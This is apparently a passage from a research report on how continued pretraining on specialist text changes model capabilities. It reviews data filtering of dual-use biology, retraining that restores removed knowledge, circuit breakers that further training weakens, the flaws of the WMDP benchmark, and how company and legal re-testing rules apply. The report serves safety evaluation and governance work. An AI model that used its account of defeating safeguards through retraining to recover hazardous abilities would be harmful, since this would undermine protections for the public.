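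Models also learn more from some specialist tokens than from others. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law*, use the starting model's perplexity on each text to estimate what it has yet to learn, and they report better results in medicine when they select text this way. Loss also depends on the learning-rate schedule, and *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a law that predicts the loss under different schedules. With these additions, developers can forecast loss in more situations, but they have to measure more first.

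### From loss to test scores

A good forecast of loss is enough to predict a model's skills only if models with the same loss have the same skills. This is close to true for models trained from scratch on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss tracks capability across changes in model size, architecture, training settings and even how text is split into tokens, as long as the pretraining data stays fixed.

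Continued pretraining changes the data on purpose, so it breaks that condition. In earlier experiments on biomedical text, part of the fall in loss came from learning the layout of abstracts. In those on scientific papers, the version of the papers that produced the best writing had a higher training loss than the raw version.

Even without continued pretraining, the link often fails. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study of models trained from scratch. They looked for a smooth relationship of the form

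score = a · exp(c · x) + b,

where x is a measure of the model's loss on a chosen text. Only 18 of the tests, or 39%, followed one. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison. For a test of answering questions in conversation, one training collection looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on program code. A developer comparing two specialist collections by loss could run into the same problem.

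How well scaling laws predict scores also depends on the details of the test. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options and differed in other ways. Scores on another test appeared to show no trend in one study only because the models' losses were too similar.

The 39% figure probably understates how well forecasting could work. Lourie and colleagues counted sudden jumps as failures of their formula, but a jump can follow an S-shaped curve, which a different formula would fit. They also say their result describes current practice and better methods may improve it.

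*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic. It reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, and it extends the law to other ratios. This is good evidence that some scores are predictable when a developer scales up one training recipe, but weaker evidence about continued pretraining, which adds tokens to a model of fixed size and also changes the kind of text.

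### How a smooth fall in loss can look like a jump

Suppose a test gives credit only if a model writes a 50-token answer without a mistake. If the average loss on the answer's tokens is L, the chance of getting all 50 right is e^(−50L).

| Loss per answer token | Typical chance of each token being right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.08 | 92.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.06 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
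| 0.04 | 96.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.02 | 98.0% | 36.8% |

The loss falls by the same amount from each row to the next, but the score rises by about 1 point at first and by 23 at the end. On a test with 100 questions, a model with a 0.7% chance of answering each one correctly will get them all wrong about half the time. An evaluator who tested only the first two or three models might conclude that training was having no effect, just before the score began to climb.

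Real tests are less strict than this example, since a problem can have many correct solutions and a model can sometimes notice and correct an error. But the same effect is likely wherever success requires many correct steps, as in writing a molecule in chemical notation or finishing a long program. Giving partial credit can reveal the gradual improvement behind a sudden jump in scores, though Lourie and colleagues cite cases where the jump remains under other scoring methods.

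van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get useful measurements from models that score near zero. They make each problem easier by a controlled amount, for instance by showing the model part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. A small model that always fails the original problem may succeed with half of the solution's words visible. The researchers then fit one S-shaped curve to the scores at every model size and every level of help, and read off the prediction for a large model with no help.

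They tested this on a series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Without hints, models below about 10²² operations scored close to zero on the GSM8K word problems, while the largest scored 25.9%. A hinted law fitted only to models with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's training compute, predicted that score to within 3 points. An ordinary law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models with up to 10²² operations to the fit reduced the error only to 12 points.

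Across several model families and three sets of problems, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. The researchers left out cases where every model scored zero or none did, so these figures cover the cases where hints can help most. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints. For the 3-point result, the hints came from a stronger model that could see the solution.

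van Adrichem and colleagues compared models of increasing size. The same approach might work for one model trained on increasing doses of specialist text, but their experiments do not test that. A specialist collection could teach a model the very facts that the hints supply, in which case the value of a hint would change during training and the curve might no longer fit.

### What a developer can forecast

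Developers can realistically forecast loss to within about 1% if they have run small trials on the same text and the planned model size, amount of text and mixture are close to those in the trials. Intern-S1's team came within 2% at a far larger scale. For a new field, developers need at least a short run on its text, and the forecast will be less reliable.

Scaling laws have no comparable record of predicting skills. The laws by Que, Gu, Goffinet and their colleagues and Ponnock's fits all predict loss, and none of these four studies checks whether the predicted loss can be used to predict test scores. The German medical experiments did fit curves to test scores, but those curves describe how the gains levelled off in one field and were not forecasts for another.

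Later training also makes the gain harder to predict. In the OctoThinker experiments, a difference between two mathematical collections appeared only after reinforcement learning, so even a perfect forecast of the score straight after continued pretraining would have missed it. To find out how much a specific skill in a new field will improve, developers still have to train the model and test it, including after any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning they expect it to receive.

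## Experiments that withhold or restore hazardous knowledge

The null results in medicine came mostly from models that had probably already been trained on the field's papers. To study a model that has not, researchers train two models from scratch in the same way, except that they remove one field's text from the second model's training data. The difference between the two models' results shows how much that text contributes. The researchers can then train the second model on the missing field and see how soon it catches up. They usually call this last step fine-tuning, but in most of these studies it is continued pretraining, because the model learns to predict raw text.

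Some of these experiments withhold text about hazardous subjects, and others use a harmless field as a stand-in. They measure loss or test scores, not whether a model could help someone cause harm.

### Withholding dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the team removed text on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The stricter of two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. The milder filter used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and restore the harmless ones. Because all the models trained on the same number of tokens, the filtered models were trained on slightly more text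 about other subjects.

The team tested the models on the biology part of the widely used Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Subject experts wrote that part's 1,273 multiple-choice questions, each with four options.

This test has a serious flaw, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% without reading the questions. After the usual correction for guessing, that score would still imply knowledge of 28% of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the test. A model that knew none of the relevant biology but had learned to choose the longest answer would have scored only about 4 percentage points lower, so the flaw could have hidden most of the effect of filtering. Further training could also appear to restore a filtered model's knowledge when it had only taught the model to exploit the wording of the answers.

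The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. The first has the 868 questions that remained after they dropped those that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer after the question, adjusts it for the answer's length, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice.

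The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the first, but higher than models with safeguards added after training. They did not appear to do worse on 53 academic subjects outside the relevant parts of biology, or on tests of common sense and reading. The removed text had evidently supplied most of the hazardous knowledge tested, and the remaining text did not make up for it.

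The largest difference appeared when the team tried to restore the missing knowledge. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add to a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards of this kind. Even training on text unrelated to biology quickly weakened circuit breaking, while the filtered models' proxy scores stayed the same. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model fail the test for different reasons. A model with circuit breaking still has the knowledge, and almost any further training can expose it again, whereas a filtered model has to learn it.

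O'Brien and colleagues caution that this resistance is modest in absolute terms, because anyone able to do some retraining could probably do more. They expect obtaining suitable text to be a bigger obstacle than computing. Their own attempts set only a lower bound on what retraining could recover, since a more skilled team might do better. The filtered models could also still use knowledge supplied in the prompt. They did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer, much as the general models in KaliBench did far better with documentation.

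In an unsuccessful experiment from the same project, the team added biology text that a language model had rewritten to be wrong, expecting this to further reduce the filtered models' knowledge. Training on it often raised their proxy scores instead. False statements should not teach correct answers, so the team suspects that the models became familiar enough with biological language to exploit remaining clues in the tests. A higher proxy score after retraining therefore doesn't always mean that a model has recovered knowledge.

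### Medicine as a harmless stand-in

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because its models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability. The researchers trained the models on educational web pages and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. One method dropped whole documents, while the other kept every document but hid the medical tokens in it. The second method is more precise because it can hide the medical tokens in a single sentence about an infection and keep the rest of a page about farming.

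Rathi and Radford calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical text. When individual tokens were hidden during training, the largest model only matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents instead put it level with an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. The gap grew with model size under both methods.

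The figure of 7,000 corresponds to a smaller difference in loss than one might expect, because loss falls slowly as computing increases. If every tenfold increase in computing lowered the medical loss by 10%, a model set back by a factor of 7,000 would have a loss about 50% higher than the unfiltered model's, and one set back by a factor of 30 would have a loss about 17% higher. The figure also does not mean that restoring the knowledge would take 7,000 times as much training.

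The effect was still large enough to show up in practical tests. After the researchers fine-tuned the largest models to answer questions, the filtered ones scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not noticeably decline in subjects outside biology and medicine. On common health questions, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers of the models with hidden tokens to be about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Removing whole documents had a milder effect. Even without filtering, smaller models did too badly on the exam questions to show an effect, so the evidence that filtering has more effect in larger models comes only from loss.

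Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models on medical papers until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. They did the same with a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after training (unlearning). At the largest size, the model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model, and the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much.

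That second ratio is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, even though both teams removed whole documents. The teams studied different fields and compared filtering with different safeguards, but the choice of measure probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions, while Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical papers. Loss can fall when a model has learned only a field's style, which it picks up before many of the facts, as the German medical experiments showed.

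Glarou and Jaggi (2026) provide further evidence for this explanation in *DETER*. They removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. To match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, the largest filtered model needed extra medical text equal to less than 0.001% of its original training text. That is too little to teach a model much medicine, so the filtered model was probably adjusting from web pages to the style of research papers, which the unfiltered model had not had the chance to do.

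Glarou and Jaggi also tested a way to strengthen the filter. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss, as a multiple of the amount it needed with filtering alone.

| Parameters | Hiding medical tokens | Removing documents, then unlearning | Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining |
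|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

Suppression barely changed the loss on general text but made the models somewhat worse at biology questions. Its advantage over filtering alone grew quickly with model size. The researchers changed the settings for suppression and for hiding tokens at the largest size, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Even the largest multiple applies to a very small amount of text. The suppressed model with 1.03 billion parameters caught up after reading about 0.01% as much text as in its original training.

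### Larger models and incomplete filters

Other fields show the same relationship between filtering and model size. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters while withholding text about fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones in the withheld fields but stayed close to them in everything else.

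Roland and colleagues suggest this is because most of what a small model learns from virology papers is how English sentences work, which it can learn from any other text. A large model learns that early, so more of its later improvement in virology must come from text about virology. If they are right, experiments on small models underestimate how much a field's text contributes to a large one. But they measured only loss and trained just one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

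The researchers also tested filtering when only half of the training text had labels showing its field. The filter could not remove the unlabelled half, and on the fields they were supposed to lack, the resulting models did as well as unfiltered models given 85% of the full training. Half of a field's text can evidently provide most of the benefit, which fits the diminishing returns in the experiments on dose. The project's main purpose was to build a model with a detachable module for each field. When the researchers removed those modules, the model did only as well as an unfiltered one given 60% of the full training, so this method worked much better than filtering when labels were missing.

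OpenAI found something similar in a much larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections when it pretrained gpt-oss, the open model it released in 2025. Compared with o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as could be expected from its general ability. The two models probably differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. It also involves only a reduction in text, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer removed a subject completely.

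In the same study, Wallace and colleagues estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss by giving it specialised training in biology and security. The resulting model scored below OpenAI's o3 overall. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" capability level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues did not make a final judgement about the model's risk. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, so their result does not show how much continued pretraining could add.

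### Protein models

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, as BERT learns by predicting hidden words. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with and without proteins from viruses. Their widest filter removed about 5% of the training entries.

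One test asks a model to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then compares the ranking with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table shows how much the score rose between the smallest and largest models.

| Proteins in the test | Unfiltered models | Filtered models | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 | 36% |
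| Other | +0.232 | +0.231 | 99% |

Making the filtered models larger therefore brought almost the full benefit for non-viral proteins but only 36% of it for viral ones. That figure is uncertain, with a 95% range of 13% to 60%, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. Most of the drop in viral scores came from a single family of viruses, and filtering barely changed the scores for some other families.

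When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the kind of data they were missing, the models regained nearly all of their lost performance at every size tested. This took modest computing resources, though that estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing suitable data. The retrained models became slightly worse at predicting other proteins, but this loss was small compared with what they had regained. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary by the British government institute whose staff helped to run the study, calls filtering effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

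Filtering had more effect as models grew in both the protein study and the studies of text models, but the results on retraining differed. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed retraining equal to a smaller share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share. Part of this difference arises because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text to begin with, which makes any fixed amount of retraining a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

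That can't be the whole explanation, because the absolute amount of data needed to catch up also changed in opposite directions as models grew. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the largest model trained without medical documents needed slightly less medical text to catch up than the smallest one. The larger protein models needed more data than the smaller ones because, according to Maiwald and colleagues, they started so much further behind that learning faster didn't make up the difference.

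The type of data may account for the rest. Even without medical documents, a language model's training text mentions bodies, drugs and diseases, and a larger model probably learns more from these passages. Protein data seems to provide less of this indirect information. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, performance fell mostly on those groups, which suggests that the models learned little about one group from data on another.

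The studies also appear to disagree about whether filtering is a strong safeguard, largely because they compare it with different things. O'Brien and colleagues emphasise that filtering lasts much longer than safeguards added later. Maiwald and colleagues emphasise that retraining is affordable, and argue that this also holds for the models in *Deep Ignorance* if someone already has suitable text. Both can be right, since O'Brien and colleagues also describe the absolute amount of retraining as fairly small.

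### Proxy scores and real-world ability

High scores on the biology part of WMDP are now common. Four open models scored between 78% and 86% (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026).

Two of the four, Qwen3-Coder and Code World Model itself, are mainly programming models, so a high score isn't enough to identify the models that could help with something dangerous. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored about 50%, far below these models, so the paper's results may not carry over to current models.

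Choosing from four options on the test does not show whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation or could apply its knowledge in a multi-step task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the chemistry part, which has 408 questions, and warns that differences in score do not directly establish differences in the ability to misuse chemistry. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a lower score after a safeguard does not prove that the hazardous ability has gone, and that results on written tests may not predict performance in a laboratory.

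*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the leading language models of mid-2025, which had outperformed experts on several written biology tests, would help novices with laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on a series of biology tasks. Half could use the models and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

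The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could not rule out the possibility that access to the models more than doubled the success rate. People with access had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may well have helped a little, but much less than one would expect from their written test scores.

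Lack of hands-on skill only partly explains the trial's result. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Newer models give accurate advice more often, so the trial probably understates how much current models would help. None of the filtering studies included a comparable trial, and it remains unknown how much a retrained model's gain on a proxy test would change what a person could do.

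## What the measurements mean for safety arguments and re-testing rules

An inability argument rests on tests of one version of a model. If someone later trains that model on specialist text, the results may no longer apply to the version in use. How much this matters depends on how far below the danger level the tested model scored, how much the new training can raise that score, and whether any rule requires the developer to test again.

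### The 2024 cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model is too limited to create unacceptable risks of computer attacks.

1. The developer lists the ways the model could contribute to serious harm. Each of these risk models combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a security apprentice could. The developer concentrates on the easiest routes to harm, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
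2. The developer chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the real activity, such as capture-the-flag exercises. Ideally, people at each skill level attempt the same exercises, and their scores set the thresholds.
3. Evaluators test the model, alone or with human help, and show that it stays below the threshold.
4. The developer argues that the evaluators brought out everything the model could do. For the most capable attackers, this means improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort makes little difference.
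5. The developer sets the thresholds low enough that a somewhat better result in the real world would still not be dangerous.

The template also includes a plan for revising the argument when circumstances change, and another for taking the system offline if the argument fails.

If a model is trained on specialist text after testing, the third step no longer supports the conclusion. The test result is still correct for the model that was tested, but the added training has produced a different model. The fourth step does not solve this problem, because it concerns abilities the model already has. For example, the results of fine-tuning the ordinary Qwen3 models on vulnerable code did little to predict the results of the same fine-tuning after MiST's mid-training.

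Goemans and colleagues discuss a similar weakness. A state might own a private database of vulnerabilities and could get better results by fine-tuning on it than the evaluators did. They address this with the fifth step, a conservative threshold. Unless the developer tests again, that threshold is also the only part of the original argument that can allow for the effect of continued pretraining.

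### How wide the margin has to be

Suppose security apprentices solve 50% of a set of exercises and the model solves 40%, a margin of 10 points. In the MiST experiments, mid-training added 4.8 points on average when the fine-tuning stayed the same, but it added 15.7 on one task. A 10-point margin would exceed the average gain but not the largest one. The developer needs to know the likely gain on the particular skill in the risk model, because an average over a dozen tests can hide it.

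Those gains also come from tests of knowledge and analysis, while the template relies on practical exercises. Without before-and-after results on such exercises, a developer can't tell from these gains how wide the margin should be. A small improvement at each step of a task could produce a larger improvement in how often the model completes the whole task. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time completes about 11% of attempts. At 85% per step, it completes about 20%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them, which is too simple for a real task.

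Anthropic's 2023 policy expressed its margin as a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which means training compute adjusted for improvements in method. In a review a year later, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. The company replaced the sixfold figure with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results.

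The margins in current policies rest mostly on judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical level between assessments. Google may test more often if progress makes this buffer too small. Neither company gives a number for how much later training could add to a model's capabilities, and the published measurements would not yet support a precise one.

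### What triggers a new evaluation

The three companies' current policies have no rule that mentions continued pretraining. Their rules refer to changes in capability, which the developer has to notice before the rules can apply.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to reporting on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic must also provide a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The comparison covers chemical and biological weapons, dangerous misalignment and automated research. A similar rule applies to models used only internally. If Anthropic trained an existing model further on chemistry text, it would have to decide whether better chemistry skills alone made the model significantly more capable.

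Google fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version only if two conditions hold: the version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check the first condition, Google examines versions of the model at the end of a post-training run. This timing makes sense because some gains from specialist text appear only after later training.

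The weaker part of Google's check is the evidence it uses, which consists of facts such as the model's size and origin, and its scores on general benchmarks. Specialist training can raise scores in one field while general scores stay flat or fall, as happened with Foundation-Sec-8B and RedSage. Google says it may also run light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities, which would be more likely to catch such a change, but it does not promise to.

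OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it, and small updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a fine-tuned version of a model below the "High" level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a large increase in capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework.

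OpenAI wrote the second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its wording comes closest to addressing further training on specialist text. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", for example by a material change in capabilities "through further post-training". It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

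| Policy | Current trigger | Earlier trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release of a significantly more capable model; risk reports every 3–6 months | Four times the effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements (three months before October 2024) |
| Google, April 2026 | New capabilities or better performance in a later version, if these could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Six times the effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
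| OpenAI, April 2025, under revision | A release or update with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | – |
| OpenAI, 2026, for EU law | Reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the risk has been undermined; six-monthly check | – |

The earlier numerical triggers no longer apply. Google's came from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, which described them as aims. *Version 2.0* said only that the company intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". The September 2025 version introduced the rule about new capabilities or better performance. The 2026 version added the second condition, which gives Google more room to decide that a better model does not need a full assessment.

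The change from a numerical threshold to a judgement about capabilities means that re-testing rules can cover training on specialist text. A few billion tokens would never have triggered a rule based on a fourfold increase in raw computing. But the new approach works only if the developer tests the right capability, and outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The paper criticised phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it kept a commitment. The scores cover only written policies, so a company could do more testing than its policy requires.

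### Legal responsibility and the duty to re-test

In the European Union, who is legally responsible for a modified model is a separate question from whether anyone must test it again. Under the AI Act, a model's "provider" must document how it trained the model, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a rough criterion for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This criterion does not measure how dangerous the change is. It also does not affect a developer that further trains its own model, because that developer is already the provider.

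Duties to re-test come from the rules on systemic risk. Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing those risks. OpenAI's governance framework is its public summary of that document. The triggers for reassessment that OpenAI describes in the summary, such as a material change in capabilities, do not depend on a fixed amount of computing. A provider could therefore have to reassess its own model after a small training run.

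A company that further trains another developer's open-weight model on specialist text, using less than a third of the computing that trained the original, would not normally become the provider. The original developer remains responsible for the original model but may never learn of the change. Developers of open-weight models therefore need a safety margin before release that covers much of the capability later users might add.

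California's SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes a company's wording more important, since a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test after every training run.

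### A worked example from astronomy

A specialist training run can fall far below a one-third threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model for the astronomy model AstroSage 8B, on about 15 trillion tokens. The AstroSage team's two passes through its astronomy collection added 6.6 billion.

Training compute is usually estimated as six operations per parameter per token. Both training runs used 8 billion parameters, so their estimated compute is proportional to the number of tokens.

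| | Tokens | Operations | Share of original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33.3% |
| Astronomy text, two passes | 6.6 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.044% |

The team would have needed about 760 times as much text to reach the threshold. Including fine-tuning, which used nearly twice as many tokens as continued pretraining, raises the share to only about 0.13%. Repeating the same collection to reach the threshold would not be sensible, because it would take about 1,500 passes and models in the experiments on small collections began to overfit after about five.

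The finished model still gained 6.2 percentage points on the cleaned astronomy test, partly from fine-tuning. An inability argument for astronomy with a 5-point margin would have failed after a modification that used about a thousandth of the original training compute.

The EU's rules on systemic risk also don't apply automatically to Llama 3.1 8B. The AI Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B used. Continued pretraining of a much larger model on a similar proportion of specialist text would still fall far below the one-third threshold.

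### Why compute is a poor guide

Compute measures the amount of training but not its content. A developer could exceed a compute threshold by training on general web pages and hardly change the model's knowledge of a particular field. Similarly, general text had almost no effect on mathematics performance in the control experiment by Shao and colleagues.

The effect also depends on what the model already knows, as the French medical experiments showed, and on details such as its token vocabulary. The two chemistry versions of Llama 3 8B trained on the same 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the model's original training data, but the one with the expanded vocabulary converted about twelve times as many chemical names correctly. A compute threshold would not have distinguished between them.

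Code Llama's gains on HumanEval were almost the same whether the added training was below or above one third of the original amount. Meta had trained all sizes of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. It then added 500 billion tokens (25%) to the smallest model and 1 trillion (50%) to the largest.

A re-testing threshold set as a fixed share of the original training run also becomes less sensitive as developers train their models for longer. Five billion specialist tokens are 0.25% of a 2-trillion-token run and 0.03% of a 15-trillion-token run. The longer run produces a stronger general model, which may need the specialist text less. But if the developer removed a subject from the training data, the share doesn't measure how much the model could learn from text on that subject.

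A compute threshold is a practical way to assign legal responsibility for filling in the documents, because a company can calculate the number before it starts training and a regulator can check it without agreeing on a test. These advantages are much weaker reasons to use compute to decide whether a model has become dangerous.

### Whether to re-test after every specialist addition

One argument for always re-testing is that the gains are uneven. Nobody can yet reliably forecast how much a specific skill will improve, even when they can predict the loss to within 1%, so a developer who skips the test is guessing. The guess is worst for a model that never had the relevant text, because in the filtering experiments fairly modest retraining could close even large gaps in proxy scores.

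The delayed gains in OctoThinker and MiST strengthen this case. If each stage looks too minor to justify a test, a developer could complete several without noticing the total change. Comparing each new version with the last fully tested one avoids this problem, and Google's policy takes that approach.

However, training a strong general model on additional specialist text probably changes little in most cases. In the independent medical re-tests, most specialist models tied with or did worse than their starting models, and many of the larger gains elsewhere also involved extensive fine-tuning. A hospital that trains a general model on patient notes has little reason to commission a biological weapons assessment. Newer general models have also improved more from one generation to the next than most specialist models did from added text, so evaluators with limited time may find more by testing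 new generations thoroughly.

Testing also takes time and money. Goemans and colleagues describe experiments with human participants as costly and difficult to design, and the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks and involved 153 people. Anthropic's experience suggests that a strict schedule can make tests worse. In 2024 the company lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, explaining that frequent testing was taking time away from more thorough tests and better methods. Its review of the first year found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering. Even a recent test is poor support for an inability argument if it was rushed and missed an ability.

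These objections are good reasons not to repeat a full assessment every time, but they apply only weakly to a short automated test in the field the added text covers. Once built, such a test costs little to run on a new version compared with a human trial. OpenAI already describes "lighter-touch" evaluations for cases where it believes a model's risk profile may have changed, and Google describes something similar, but each company decides for itself whether to run them.

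A re-testing rule consistent with the measurements would depend on the subject of the added text and what the model had already learned, instead of the number of tokens. A developer would run the short test whenever it added a substantial amount of text on or closely related to a hazardous subject, after completing any planned fine-tuning. It would repeat the full assessment if the score used up a set share of the margin, such as half. Models with filtered training data would need the strictest version of the rule, because text adds more to models that have not already learned its content. Testing for ordinary additions in unrelated fields could wait until the next scheduled assessment.

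Such a rule would still miss some cases. Text about programming can improve a model's security skills without looking like security text, and a short test could have flaws like those of WMDP. The developer would also have to choose suitable prompts for both the new model and its starting model, as Jeong and colleagues did.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal concerns reinforcement learning, but continued pretraining raises the same difficulty. A developer can describe the data and its safeguards in advance, but can't say with much confidence what the model will be able to do afterwards.

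### Where inability arguments still carry weight

Developers of leading models have gradually lost the ability to make some of these arguments. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

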